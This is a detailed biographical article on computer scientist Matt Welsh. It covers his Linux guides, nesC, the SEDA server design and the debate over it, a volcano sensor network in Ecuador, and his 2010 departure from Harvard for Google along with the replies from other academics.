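# Matt Welsh: systems researcher, Google engineer and co-founder of Fixie.ai

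## Who Matt Welsh is and the posts he has held

Matt Welsh is a Seattle-based computer scientist and software engineer. He is Head of AI Systems at Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. According to AI Engineer's speaker profile *Matt Welsh*, his work there centres on government, defence and national security. He was previously a professor at Harvard and an engineering director at Google, and he co-founded the AI start-up Fixie.ai, now called Ultravox AI.

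Different audiences know Welsh for different things. A short Fortune profile, *What’s Next for the Guy Who Told Mark Zuckerberg Not to Drop* (Pressman, 2019), described him as best known for tiny wireless computers, some of which had measured a volcano in Ecuador. Specialists in server software would more likely have named SEDA, his graduate-school design for servers that keep working when they receive more requests than they can answer. Academics may remember him for resigning from Harvard in 2010, months after getting tenure as a professor, to stay at Google. He is probably now best known for "The End of Programming", an essay published around the turn of 2023 in which he predicted that AI would replace writing programs by hand.

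SEDA and the volcano network both belong to systems research, the branch of computer science that designs, builds and measures operating systems, networks and large services. A result in this field is usually a working system plus measurements of it, so access to machines and real users matters a lot. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university grants after reviewing several years of a professor's work. The essay is about language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, including program code, in response to instructions.

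### Posts and dates

Welsh's website lists his employers in order but without dates. His *Curriculum Vitae* gives dates, often to the day, through his arrival at OctoML in April 2020. The dates for his later posts come from speaker profiles and a business directory and are less precise.

| Dates | Organisation | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Cornell University | BS in computer science |
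| December 1999 | University of California, Berkeley | MS in computer science |
| December 2002 | University of California, Berkeley | PhD in computer science |
| August 2002 – July 2003 | Intel Research, Berkeley | Senior researcher |
| July 2003 – June 2007 | Harvard University | Assistant professor |
| July 2007 – June 2010 | Harvard University | Associate professor |
| July 2010 – July 2011 | Harvard University | Full professor, with tenure |
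| June 2010 – March 2019 | Google | Principal engineer and engineering director, Chrome Mobile |
| March 2019 – January 2020 | Xnor.ai | Principal engineer |
| January – April 2020 | Apple | Technical lead and manager of the former Xnor platform team |
| April 2020 – about 2022 | OctoML (later OctoAI) | Senior vice-president of engineering |
| 2022 – early 2024 | Fixie.ai | Co-founder; chief executive, then chief architect |
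| Undated, perhaps from March 2024 | Ziggylabs | Founder |
| Undated, probably by January 2025 | Aryn | Chief architect |
| Undated, to the present | Palantir | Head of AI Systems |

Welsh's posts at Harvard and Google overlapped by a year because he was on leave from Harvard. He started at Google on 28 June 2010, three days before his full professorship began, and held the professorship until 1 July 2011. Pressman describes him as on sabbatical when Google's problems drew him in. Pressman made this remark in passing nine years later, but it fits the dates. It also fits an October 2010 blog post, *In Defense of Mark Zuckerberg* (Welsh, 2010), in which Welsh still wrote as a Harvard professor with seven years of teaching behind him, although he had been at Google for more than three months. He announced his resignation that November.

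Welsh's CV dates his doctoral thesis to 8 December 2002, but his *Publications and Talks* dates it to August, the month he began at Intel. Perhaps he finished the text in August and Berkeley accepted it in December. Either way, he went straight from his doctoral work to Intel. Pressman reports that Google also offered him a job in 2002 and that he turned it down.

Welsh's move from Google to Xnor.ai in 2019 started a run of shorter posts. Xnor.ai made image-recognition software that could run on cheap, low-power hardware without sending its data to a remote server. One of its programs could find and track people and objects in live video, at 30 frames a second, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. Xnor (2019) announced the appointment on 21 February. By then Chrome for Android was a mature product, and Welsh told Pressman that he no longer felt he was learning much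 from running a big team on it. He had signed a 2018 letter asking Google for more transparency about its AI work, but said this was not why he was leaving. According to his résumé, he built parts of Xnor.ai's software himself and managed two teams totalling 12 engineers.

Apple bought Xnor.ai in January 2020. Welsh stayed about three months, then went to OctoML, a Seattle start-up whose software adapts machine-learning models to run efficiently on different hardware. By his count, the number of engineers there grew from about 10 to more than 70 in two years. One entry titled *Matt Welsh* in The Org, a business directory, gives more than 80. A second entry with the same title appears to date his start at Fixie.ai to March 2022, which would fit two years at OctoML. It also lists him as a technical adviser to OctoML for a time, so his work for the two companies may have overlapped.

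There is little information about Welsh's posts after Fixie.ai. According to AI Engineer, he left in early 2024 and then joined Aryn, a start-up that uses AI to search and analyse large collections of documents. Welsh himself also lists Ziggylabs and some volunteer computer-science teaching at Trillium Academy, a high school, between Fixie.ai and Aryn. The Org lists him at an unnamed "stealth" start-up (one that does not yet say publicly what it makes) from March 2024. This is quite possibly Ziggylabs, though nothing confirms it.

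Welsh probably joined Aryn during 2024. The best evidence is a January 2025 conference paper on a system for analysing documents with language models, which lists him among its 14 authors. People usually write such papers some months before the conference. O'Reilly's *Matt Welsh* lists him as an engineer at Aryn, while GOTO's *Matt Welsh* and his own site give his title as chief architect. None of these profiles has a start date for Palantir.

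Welsh also co-founded AID Networks, an early-stage company developing wireless sensors for emergency medicine, according to the speaker's biography for his *Sensor Networks Workshop 05* talk, from his Harvard years. He leaves the company out of his own lists. Fixie.ai was therefore not his first start-up, but it was the first where he worked full time as a founder.

### Guides for the first Linux users

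People were reading Welsh's work before he earned a degree. Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds first released in 1991, had no company behind it in its early years to print a manual or answer users' calls. A newcomer had to divide up a hard disk, copy the system from a stack of floppy disks, and write settings files for the screen, modem and printer. A mistake in dividing the disk could erase whatever was already on the machine.

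Volunteers filled the gap with HOWTOs, each a practical guide to one job or one kind of hardware. Welsh wrote several, along with articles for the magazine Linux Journal. He also worked on how to publish the HOWTOs. Some readers had only a plain text screen, others wanted a printed copy, and a few had one of the first web browsers. If an author had kept a separate version for each, the three would soon have become inconsistent.

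Welsh devised LinuxDoc, a format that lets an author produce plain text, printable pages or web pages from a single file. The author marks what each piece of text is, such as a section heading, a list item or a command to type, and conversion programs handle its appearance. Version 1.1 of the software came out in June 1994, when Welsh was still an undergraduate at Cornell.

His two books covered the same ground at greater length. *Linux Installation and Getting Started*, published by SSC in February 1995, taught beginners how to obtain, install, use and maintain Linux. The text also circulated free of charge. Welsh first wrote *Running Linux* with Lar Kaufman, and the computing publisher O'Reilly released it the same year. By its fifth edition, in December 2005, Matthias Kalle Dalheimer was a co-author. Five editions in ten years suggest that the book was in demand, even with so much free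 material about Linux available.

The guides led to early public speaking. In December 1995, months before he graduated, he gave the keynote "Imminent Death of UNIX Predicted?" for the Linux track at a San Francisco meeting of the Digital Equipment Corporation's user society.

### Faster messages between computers

Welsh wrote his first research papers at Cornell with Anindya Basu and Thorsten von Eicken, about how long it takes one computer to send a message to another. Normally a program sends data by handing it to the operating system, which checks the request, copies the data and instructs the network card. The receiving machine does the same in reverse. These steps use processor time, and for a short message they can take longer than transmission over the cable. The delay matters most when a group of machines works on one calculation and has to exchange many small messages.

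U-Net, the design the Cornell group worked on, lets a program send messages without going through the operating system each time. The operating system checks the program's rights once and sets up a private channel for it. The program then places its messages in a queue in memory, and the network card collects them directly. Other programs cannot read or disturb the channel, because the operating system set its limits at the start.

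A paper from August 1996 described how to get low delays out of Fast Ethernet, then a cheap and common kind of office network. Another, from February 1997, compared Fast Ethernet with ATM, a more specialised technology from the telephone industry. A third, from that August, addressed a problem created by the design itself. A card that reads a program's memory directly needs that memory's physical address, but operating systems move programs' memory about while the programs run. The paper proposed building some of the memory management into the network interface, to keep the card's addresses consistent with the operating system's.

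Welsh spent the academic year 1996–97 in Britain, at Cambridge and Glasgow, and then began graduate work at Berkeley under David Culler. He continued his network research there, working with Culler and David Oppenheimer to extend U-Net so that each program could customise the network interface. His 1999 master's thesis was on fast communication for Java programs. Java protects programmers from many errors, but at that time it gave them little direct access to the hardware.

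### nesC, a language for tiny sensors

At Intel Research in 2002–03, Welsh moved from servers to wireless sensors, joining Culler and others who worked on them. These were battery-powered devices with an 8-bit processor, a low-power radio and a few kilobytes of working memory. Such a device has to react at once when a radio message comes in or a timer runs out, whatever else it is doing. Larger computers usually handle this with threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, but each thread needs its own reserve of memory, and a sensor has very little. Errors are also serious, since the device may be out of reach for months with nobody to restart it.

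nesC (the name stands for "network embedded systems C") is a version of the programming language C for these conditions. The programmer builds an application out of components and states which one connects to which. A component that needs something slow, such as a sensor reading, asks for it and carries on at once, and a signal arrives when the reading is ready. Nothing has to sit and wait, so a single reserve of memory is enough for the whole program.

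The language also requires all components and their connections to be fixed before the program runs, and the program cannot allocate more memory while running. Programmers on ordinary computers would find these limits restrictive, but they allow the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, to analyze the whole application. The compiler can remove unused code and warn of data races, errors in which one activity changes a value while another is partway through using it. Data races are among the hardest faults to find by testing because they depend on exact timing and may appear only once in weeks.

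The group presented nesC in June 2003 at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. Ten years later the paper received the conference's award for its most influential work, and according to Welsh's résumé it has been cited more than 2,500 times. David Gay is the first author, followed by Philip Levis, Rob von Behren, Welsh, Eric Brewer and Culler. After the 2003 presentation, Welsh built his research group at Harvard around sensors of this kind.

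### The operating systems course and "The Social Network"

Welsh arrived at Harvard in July 2003 and first taught the undergraduate operating systems course the following spring, earning a student rating of 4.8 out of 5. Mark Zuckerberg took the course and started Facebook that same term. Welsh tried to talk him out of leaving Harvard for it because the idea seemed too close to the existing social networks MySpace and Friendster. Facebook later offered Welsh a job, which he declined.

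The 2010 film "The Social Network", about the founding of Facebook, has a scene set in this class, with the actor Brian Palermo as Welsh. Welsh says that the lecture notes on virtual memory shown on screen are his, but that the rest is fiction and Zuckerberg never stormed out of the room. The screenwriter made up the problem that Zuckerberg solves on his way out, and Welsh sent in a small correction to it after seeing the script. He thought the film was unfair to Zuckerberg, whom he remembered as a quiet and likeable student. He also wrote that it was a good thing Zuckerberg had ignored his advice.

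## Research on overloaded servers and volcano sensors

Welsh started work on SEDA around 1999, when websites often failed just as they became popular. A mention on a well-read news site could multiply a small site's traffic more than a hundredfold, and few owners could keep enough spare machines for such a peak. Welsh, Culler and Brewer therefore assumed in *SEDA* (2001) that any server would sometimes get more requests than it could answer, and designed for that case.

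They wanted a server's output to rise with demand until the machine was full and then stay level. Waiting times would grow in proportion to the number of clients, and all clients would share the delay. Past a certain load, the output of real servers tended to fall, and waits grew so long that users thought the site had crashed.

### Threads and event loops

The most common design gave each request its own thread. This is easy to program, because the code for one request reads from top to bottom. When a thread has to wait for the disk, the operating system switches to another. But every thread takes up memory, every switch uses processor time, and threads delay each other when they need the same data. In a small test on a four-processor machine, Welsh and colleagues found that output rose as they added the first threads, then dropped substantially once there were a great many.

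Many servers avoided this by capping the number. Apache, a popular web server, used 150 processes in the version they tested, each handling one connection at a time. The cap protects the machine, but other clients have to wait to connect. A client that fails to connect tries again after increasingly long pauses, up to two minutes on the Linux of the time. The server program can't inspect requests from clients that are still waiting, so it can't reject the requests that need many resources and accept those that need few.

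An event loop uses very few threads, typically one per processor. Each thread works through a queue of small events, such as "data has arrived" or "the disk read has finished". The program records how far each request has got, and each event moves one request forward a step. In the same small test, output stayed level with up to about a million tasks waiting. The weakness is that if any step stops to wait, perhaps for a disk, every other request behind that thread waits too. The programmer also has to decide the order in which to handle events, and may have to work it out again when adding a feature.

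### One request through SEDA

SEDA, short for staged event-driven architecture, combines the two designs. It splits a server into stages, each a piece of the program with its own input queue and small pool of threads. Welsh wrote a Java platform called Sandstorm to supply the queues, threads and network handling. He built Haboob, a web server with ten stages, on top of Sandstorm.

When a browser asks Haboob for a page, one stage reads the request from the network and puts it in the queue of a second stage, which works out what the browser wants. The request then goes to the page cache, which keeps recently used pages in memory. If the page is there, another stage sends it over the network. If it isn't, a disk stage fetches the file first. A thread in the disk stage may have to wait, but the page cache has its own threads, which can keep handling other requests.

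Each stage also has controllers, small routines that adjust its settings while it runs. One controls the number of threads. In the run that Welsh and colleagues describe, it checked the queue every 2 seconds and added a thread if more than 100 items were waiting, up to 20 threads per stage. It removed any thread idle for more than 5 seconds. For the disk stage, they lowered the threshold to 10 items to make the effect easier to see. As the number of clients grew, the disk stage needed fewer threads because the operating system was by then holding more of the files in memory, and the controller adapted without anyone having predicted the change.

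Another controller sets how many items a stage takes from its queue at once. Large batches save processor time but make some requests wait longer, so the controller looks for the smallest batch that keeps output high. A queue can also refuse new items when it reaches a limit. The program can then make the previous stage wait, send the user an error message, or offer a simpler page. Refusing some requests so that the rest get answers in reasonable time is called load shedding.

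The group checked the thread controller against theory with a different program, a router for the file-sharing network Gnutella. They made every search message hold a thread for an extra 20 milliseconds. If λ messages arrive per second, a share p of them are searches, and each search takes L seconds, then the router needs

n = λ × p × L

threads to keep up. Searches made up 15% of the traffic. At 200 messages a second the formula gives 0.6, so one thread is enough. At 400 it gives 1.2. With only one thread, the average delay for a simple message jumped from 36 milliseconds at the lower rate to about 3.5 seconds at the higher one. At 1,000 messages a second the router ran out of memory and crashed. The formula calls for 3 threads at that load, and with the controller switched on the router added two to the one it had. The delay was then 16 milliseconds.

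### The 2001 tests

The main test compared Haboob with Apache and with Flash, an efficient event-loop server from Rice University. Simulated clients requested files from a 3.31-gigabyte collection, far more than fitted in memory. Each client waited for its answer, paused 20 milliseconds and asked again. With 1,024 clients the results were:

| Server | Output (megabits per second) | Mean response (milliseconds) | Longest response (seconds) | Fairness |
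|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 173 | 475 | 93.7 | 0.80 |
| Flash | 173 | 665 | 37.4 | 0.99 |
| Haboob | 201 | 547 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

The fairness score is 1 when every client completes the same number of requests. If a fifth of the clients completed none and the rest completed equal numbers, it would be 0.80.

Haboob's output was about 16% higher than its rivals', a respectable result for a Java program against two written in C. The servers differed more in their longest waits. Apache had the better mean response time because clients that got one of its 150 places were served quickly, but others waited up to a minute and a half. Haboob accepted every client and made them all wait a little. Welsh and colleagues accepted a slower typical response in exchange for a predictable one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the service.

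In a second test, every request was for a page that took a lot of work to produce. Haboob now had a controller that shortened the queue sharply whenever the average response time went above 5 seconds, and lengthened it gradually when response times improved. The longest response took 22.1 seconds, and 90% took less than 11.8 seconds. To achieve this, Haboob refused 98% of requests. That figure probably overstates how many users would have gone without a page, because a refused client got its error message quickly and could ask again, so refusals accumulated much faster than finished pages. Flash did badly in this test because a bug made it close over 74% of connections without any reply.

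### The case for threads

In *Why Events Are A Bad Idea (for high-concurrency servers)* (2003), von Behren, Condit and Brewer rejected the event-based approach. All three were at Berkeley, and Brewer had co-written the SEDA paper.

They argued that threads had performed badly because of the software that managed them. Some of its routine operations slowed down as the number of threads grew. After removing most of these operations from an existing thread package, they repeated the small test from the SEDA paper and matched the event-based server with up to 100,000 threads. They also cited a 1978 argument by Hugh Lauer and Roger Needham that programs built from messages and programs built from procedure calls are mirror images, and should run equally fast if both are well made.

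If threads and events are equally fast, the choice depends on which is easier to program. Most requests to a server are independent of each other, and the code for each is a sequence of steps. Threads keep that sequence in one place. In an event-based program, one piece of code sends a request and another handles the answer, so the programmer has to save everything the second piece needs. In Ninja, an earlier Berkeley project that Welsh had also worked on, the team tried to write the recovery code with events, found it nearly impossible to get right, and used threads instead.

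To test the idea on a whole server, von Behren and colleagues wrote Knot, a 700-line web server with one thread per connection. Knot reached nearly 700 megabits a second, compared with 500 for Haboob. They attributed part of the gap to SEDA's separate pools, since Haboob had to switch threads each time a request changed stage. Haboob did so 30,000 times a second, more than six times as often as Knot.

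This criticism was fair, but the comparison mixed several factors. Haboob was written in Java and Knot in C, and the test used few files, so there was little disk work. Pariag, Brecht and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Comparing the Performance of Web Server Architectures* (2007). They improved Knot, wrote a new SEDA-like server in C++, and tuned each server separately before comparing them. The SEDA-like server and an event-based one both had up to 18% higher throughput than the best version of Knot. Managing threads took 6–10% of Knot's processor time. The researchers expected threads to do as well when connections were short and the files were already in memory, so which design performs better seems to depend a good deal on the workload.

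Pariag and colleagues also pointed out that when each client in a test waits for an answer before asking again, a slow server slows its clients down and is never really overloaded. The main 2001 test worked this way. In the tests by Pariag and colleagues, clients gave up after 15 seconds and new ones kept arriving. However, they left SEDA's controllers out of their server, so their result supports dividing a server into stages but doesn't test Welsh's method of handling overload.

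Von Behren and colleagues disagreed with Welsh about overload less than the titles suggest. They credited SEDA with showing the value of keeping a server within its limits, and agreed that programmers should be able to see the queues.

### Welsh's second thoughts

In a 2010 retrospective, Welsh conceded that giving every stage its own thread pool was the most serious mistake, because a request had to change threads several times and might queue at each busy stage. Switching threads adds little time per request under heavy load, when a stage handles many requests per switch, but it can take up most of the processing time on a lightly loaded server. He would now connect most stages with ordinary function calls, and put a queue and a separate pool only in front of slow or unpredictable work, such as reading from disk.

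He still defended SEDA's visible queues, which let a programmer find the bottleneck and reorder or drop requests there. He knew of no other fast server design that did this, since most were built for peak speed. He also admitted that his group never took full advantage of the idea and had trouble finding a benchmark that showed its benefit. The most direct evidence for it in the 2001 paper is the load-shedding test, which used an artificial workload.

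Welsh complained that later researchers kept comparing their C programs with his Java prototype, when his contribution was the design. But he had found many of Sandstorm's settings by trial and error on one set-up, and was not surprised that others couldn't reproduce its speed. By then he had heard that SEDA had influenced major systems at Google and Amazon, and that some engineers had tried it and given up.

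### A sensor network on Reventador

In November 2009, Welsh (2009) called himself a "distributed systems person" with a more recent interest in sensor networks. A network of wireless sensors like those he had worked on at Intel has limited capacity and gets its work in bursts, as a busy server does.

Volcanologists normally use data loggers that run on car batteries and solar panels. These loggers record well, but a team can carry only a few up a mountain and must return every few weeks to collect the data. *Deploying a Wireless Sensor Network on an Active Volcano* (Werner-Allen, Lorincz and colleagues, 2006) proposed using dozens of light wireless nodes to make larger studies possible. Welsh's Harvard group and their geologist colleagues had tried a first version on Tungurahua, in Ecuador, in July 2004. That network recorded more than 54 hours of low-frequency sound, according to *Monitoring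 Volcanic Eruptions with a Wireless Sensor Network* (Werner-Allen, Johnson and colleagues, 2005).

A larger deployment followed in August 2005 on Reventador, another active volcano in Ecuador. In *Fidelity and Yield in a Volcano Monitoring Sensor Network* (2006), Werner-Allen, Lorincz and colleagues judged the network by the standards of ordinary scientific instruments. Its sixteen nodes formed a 3-kilometre line down from the vent, each with a microphone, one or more seismometers and two D-cell batteries. They ran TinyOS, an operating system written in nesC. Over 19 days the network recorded 229 earthquakes, eruptions and other events.

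Each node took 100 readings a second from each sensor. Together the nodes produced at least 77 kilobits a second, and the radio could carry less than 100. Most of the data also had to hop from node to node, using the radio several times. The nodes therefore couldn't send everything, and each kept only about the last 20 minutes of data in its memory.

To pick out the interesting parts of its signal, each node computed two running averages, one quicker to respond than the other. A sudden shock raises the quick average first. When the ratio between the two passed a set limit, the node sent a short report to the base station, a laptop 4.6 kilometres away. If 30% of the active nodes reported within 10 seconds, the laptop treated the reports as a real event. It waited 30 seconds, then collected the last minute of data from one node after another, re-requesting any missing pieces. Each node stopped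 recording while it sent its data, to avoid overwriting the event. Collecting one minute of data from one node typically took about three minutes.

### Outages and missed eruptions

On 8 August the team sent a command to restart the network, hoping to fix a fault in the clocks. A bug in the software that stored data on the nodes made them restart over and over. The team couldn't repair this by radio, so they hiked back on 11 August, reaching 11 nodes before dark and the other five the next day. The network was down for three days.

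Apart from this outage, the nodes worked 96% of the time. Werner-Allen and colleagues had assumed they could run the base station on wall power, but the building's electricity was unreliable, and the station's failures affected the network for about 27% of the deployment.

They also measured yield, the share of the wanted data that the network delivered. In the median event, 68.5% of the active nodes delivered a complete minute of data. This figure covers only events that the network detected and nodes that were working at the time, so it excludes the largest source of lost data.

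That loss shows up in a comparison for 15 August, when two conventional stations nearby were recording cleanly. A seismologist went through their data by eye and found 589 events. The network had triggered on 7 of them, or about 1%. This slightly understates its performance, because the conventional seismometers could pick up much weaker shaking. Only 174 of the events were strong enough that the nodes should have sensed them too, and 136 of these happened while the network was running. Measured against those 136, the 7 detections come to about 5%.

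Another 42 of the strong events occurred while the network was collecting earlier data. Leaving these out as well would raise the detection rate only to about 7%. Werner-Allen and colleagues mainly blamed the detector's settings, which they had chosen based on their experience with sound at Tungurahua and never adjusted at Reventador. When they ran the same detector on the conventional stations' data, it found 101 of the 589 events. The settings therefore explain a lot, and the weaker seismometers and the rule that several nodes must agree probably explain much of the rest. These results cover only one day, but a 5% detection rate is probably too low to be bad luck.

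### Repairing the clocks

To trace a wave across the mountain, geologists need to know when it reached each node to within about 10 milliseconds. Giving each node a GPS receiver would have used too much power and cost too much, so the network had one receiver, and the nodes passed its time along by radio. This was accurate to about 2 milliseconds in the laboratory, but on the volcano some clocks were wrong by hours. One bug occasionally gave a node a false reading of its own clock, and the time-sharing software didn't check for implausible readings, so the error could spread to other nodes.

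The team corrected the times afterwards. They compared the time reports from the nodes with the laptop's clock and threw out any that differed by more than a second. These made up 7.8% of the reports and had a median error of 8.1 hours. They fitted straight lines to the remaining reports, each covering up to five minutes, to convert a node's own time into network time. Similar lines converted network time into GPS time. The team could then work out when each reading was taken, even if the clock had been wrong at that moment.

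To check the result, they compared one node with a conventional station 56 metres away. A seismic wave could take up to 37 milliseconds to cover that distance, and they allowed 10 more for timing error. Of 28 events, 23 fell within this 47-millisecond limit. They also calculated the speed of sound from four explosions and got an average of 339.5 metres a second, within the expected range of 337–343. The network gave a very poor count of the volcano's activity, but the recordings it returned were good enough for geologists to use.

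### Lance, Pixie and the other networks

Welsh later wrote that his group built its next system, Lance, because of the data-quality problems at Reventador. With Lance, nodes keep their recordings and first send only brief summaries. The base station estimates how useful each recording is and how much battery power fetching it would take, then collects the most useful recordings for the energy used. At Reventador the network had collected data from every active node after each trigger, and missed new eruptions while doing so.

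Pixie, an operating system for sensor nodes, lets a program check how much energy, radio capacity and storage it has left and adjust its work to fit. SEDA's queues did something similar for servers. Pixie also uses the design Welsh came to prefer for SEDA, in which several stages share one pool of threads.

His group also applied sensor networks to medicine and cities. CodeBlue monitored patients in disasters, Mercury used wearable sensors to measure the movements of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and CitySense was an outdoor test network in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

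### Tests under real conditions

Welsh's work on SEDA made him distrust simple benchmarks. In his first ones, clients repeatedly fetched the same 8-kilobyte page, and almost any server design scored about the same. He considered the standard test behind the 2001 results only slightly better. He learned more from the Gnutella router because his group connected it to the live network. After several hours, it ran out of memory and crashed. The queue lengths showed that messages were piling up for users with slow modems. The group would probably never have seen this problem in a laboratory where every connection was fast. They fixed it by closing any connection whose queue grew too long.

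The team learned much the same lesson at Reventador, with worse consequences. The restart software and the clock software had both worked in the laboratory, but the team admitted that they hadn't tested the restart code rigorously. The clock fault appeared in a later 34-hour laboratory run, so a longer test beforehand might have caught it. The team was also lucky that one of their nodes was close to a conventional station, because they hadn't planned to compare the two. Without that comparison, they would have found it much harder to tell how many events they had missed.

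In February 2009 Welsh complained that academic reviewers gave little credit for this kind of work. The complaint is related to his later view that universities are a poor place to build large systems. He wrote that researchers in the field, unlike those in a laboratory, can't keep adjusting an experiment until it works, and that systems that have to survive there usually rely on old, proven methods, which reviewers find unoriginal. For CodeBlue, his group had taken a radio protocol that others had studied only in simulation and put it on real sensor nodes. Conference reviewers at first rejected the paper, and one objected that everybody knew such protocols wouldn't work on devices that small.

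## Leaving Harvard for Google, and the case for staying

By the spring of 2010, Welsh's complaints about academic life went well beyond reviewers. That May, in *The Secret Lives of Professors*, Welsh (2010) recalled arriving at Harvard with a romantic picture of the job, with long talks with students over coffee, walks across campus and time to write code. He had never really considered another career. At Berkeley, he wrote, people believed the best students became professors and the rest went into industry. After seven years as a professor, he wasn't sure the job was for him.

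Harvard gave him tenure in early June, shortly before his leave at Google began. Readers of a June post by Welsh (2010) thought the leave was a one-year sabbatical, and one asked how to get the same arrangement. In mid-November he announced that he wasn't coming back. By then he held the Gordon McKay chair, and the news "caused quite a stir", according to The Real World of College's *Two Departures from the Professoriate*.

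### Why he resigned

Welsh gave his reasons in a blog post, "Why I'm leaving Harvard". He had no complaints about the university, praised its students and computer scientists, and said he was leaving because he loved his work at Google. There he could spend his time programming ("I get to hack all day," he wrote) and work on far larger problems than he could at any university. That mattered more to him than a professor's title or a permanent job.

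He said that grant proposals, committees and teaching had taken up much of his time at Harvard, though he later told a reader that he loved teaching and didn't count it as overhead. Raising money bothered him more. *An American Professor Weighs in on the Academic Process* quotes him as saying that the hours he spent getting funding were the biggest surprise of the job.

He also thought that academic systems research took too long to reach anyone. In what he called the cynical view, the best outcome was that an engineer at Google, Microsoft or Facebook read a professor's paper and built something like it. The engineer would probably have to change the idea drastically, and the professor would never hear about it. At Google, Welsh could write a system himself and run it on more machines than a university would ever give him. His experience with SEDA only partly fits this description, since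 he heard that companies had used it.

One anonymous reader attributed the decision entirely to money. Welsh replied that Harvard paid its tenured professors well and Google paid more, but that money wasn't why he was leaving. When another reader guessed that he would earn about 30% more, he said the difference was substantially greater. He volunteered this even though it didn't help his case, which makes his denial a little easier to believe.

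He compared the choice between academia and industry to one between baseball and soccer, and didn't claim that industry was better in general. He still recommended a PhD to people who wanted to build important systems in either place.

An anonymous reader who was about to apply for academic jobs asked Welsh why he would leave just after tenure, when the worst was over, and why a Harvard professor should write code that one of his former students could write equally well. Welsh answered that he should have left long before, but hadn't known until he got to Google that he could be happy there. He doubted that the worst was over, because Harvard's tenured professors seemed to travel more and sit on more committees than the junior ones. Three of his students would need new advisers, and he promised to keep working with them and funding them until they found them.

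He never really answered the point about his former students. He said he was happier as a builder than as a manager, and accepted that he might achieve less as a result.

### What the professors said

Michael Mitzenmacher, who headed computer science at Harvard, replied on Welsh's blog on 16 November with *Why I'm staying at Harvard* (Mitzenmacher, 2010). He agreed with much of Welsh's description. He wrote that professors rarely get to write much code and spend more of their time managing others who write it for them. He found fundraising painful too.

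He stayed because he could work on whatever interested him, with whomever he liked. He might teach, write a paper, advise a company and organise an event in the same week, and he hated being bored. He enjoyed working with undergraduates, graduate students and professors in other fields. He could also expect to keep the job for another 30 years if he kept enjoying it.

A reader objected that Mitzenmacher was a theorist, and that a university suits someone who doesn't need thousands of machines. The objection has some merit, but systems researchers also made the case for staying. Sam Madden, a systems researcher at MIT, said he couldn't have put the appeal better, and that he controlled his own schedule apart from three hours of teaching a week for most of the year. Joe Hellerstein, a database professor at Berkeley, wrote under Welsh's post that he had no boss, no short-term profits to worry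 about and no annual ranking. An anonymous reader who had worked in both places replied that a company's annual review was nothing compared with the conference committees that control an academic's career.

The professors also disagreed about how much time the overhead takes. One found that grant-writing wasted little of his time and called the issue a red herring. His graduate students were his largest commitment, and he could adjust how much time he gave them. He added that most of the professors in the discussion, including him, had top departments in mind. Another reader thought that new professors elsewhere struggled more for funding.

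### Choosing the problem

Welsh valued the freedom to choose his own problems less than Hellerstein and Mitzenmacher did. He thought an academic has to invent a challenge and then spend a lot of time convincing everyone else that it is interesting, while a company's challenges come from outside. A reader from Stanford replied that anyone who wanted to solve Google's existing problems should obviously work there, but that academics should be thinking about the next Google.

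Two months later, Welsh (2011) described how much freedom he had at Google in *Does Google do "research"?*. The company had no separate research laboratory of the usual kind. Most people with PhDs, including him, were software engineers and did much the same work as everyone else. They could publish as long as it didn't interfere with their main job. Someone who wanted to reinvent the internet would have to work hard to convince the company that it was possible and worth doing.

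This didn't trouble him, because he could find good problems in his field without looking far ahead. Some readers recommended a company laboratory instead, where staff mainly build prototypes and write papers. He knew that kind of laboratory from his year at Intel Research, and such laboratories had trouble getting their work into products. At Google he had to test and document his code and fix its bugs, and he said he loved doing so because each fix reached millions of people.

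Harvard made its tenure decision after seven years, compared with a more typical four or five. Welsh thought this far too long, but he credited it with allowing him to take big risks and still have time to change course.

### Whether universities can work at scale

David Patterson of Berkeley almost certainly wrote the longest reply to the November post. The writer joined in because the discussion had mentioned him, and Patterson is the only academic Welsh's post gives as an example of impact outside universities. The writer was also finishing his tenth group project at Berkeley, and another reader calls him Dave. Patterson's biography for RISC-V Summit, a processor design conference, describes the same way of working, in which professors and graduate students from several fields form a group and build a demonstration system, and companies turn the idea into products.

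Patterson cited a 2003 report by the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government, on 19 computing industries worth billions of dollars, including the internet, relational databases, graphical interfaces and speech recognition. In every case, he wrote, ideas had passed back and forth between universities and companies. This suggests that Welsh's cynical view left out a good deal, though a list of successes can't show how many university projects led nowhere, and it is little help in deciding where one engineer should work.

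Patterson also attributed the funding trouble to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had cut its support for university systems research after 2000. More researchers then competed for grants from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian source. He said DARPA's money was now returning but would take a while to relieve the pressure. If he was right, Welsh spent his whole time at Harvard in an unusually bad period for funding.

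Patterson thought academics were better able to work at scale than before. They could study the source code of serious commercial software and rent enough computers from cloud companies to test their ideas convincingly. He conceded that some problems had become too big for one professor and a few students. Berkeley responded by putting three to six professors and dozens of graduate students on a project.

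Harvard would have found that difficult, because it had about 17 computer scientists on its faculty and a project of Berkeley's size could have taken up a third of them. Welsh liked the department's small size but thought it needed at least five or six more faculty members to reach critical mass. Renting computers also doesn't give researchers access to users. One reader, an academic who studied social media, envied the data that researchers at Google and Facebook could get. Patterson's argument is strong for designs that researchers can test with simulated traffic, but much weaker for systems whose difficulties appear only when millions of people use them.

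He has continued to defend university research. *The Innovation Engine • Government-funded Academic Research* (2026) reviews an article in which he argues that publicly funded academic research leads to faster, more effective and freer development than private work.

### Students or users

Several professors thought Welsh had overlooked their most important product, their students. A sensor networks researcher wrote in academicsfreedom's *Leaving academia for Industry* (2010) that they learned best by teaching and couldn't imagine leaving academia. Another professor wrote that great code had mattered most to him in his early 30s, but now that he was in his late 40s, great students did.

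Another reader asked why nobody had mentioned the public good, since a company keeps its best ideas to itself while they are still valuable. Welsh replied that about 80 undergraduates a year took his introductory course and about a dozen graduate students took his seminar. He estimated that a few hundred people read his papers and that fewer could use them. He said his work at Google affected millions of people every day.

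These numbers measure very different things. A course may change what a student does for decades, while a faster web page saves someone a few seconds. He was probably also too modest about his papers, given the thousands of citations to nesC. The question about his former students applies here too, since Google could have hired someone else to improve its software, though Harvard could have hired someone else to teach the course.

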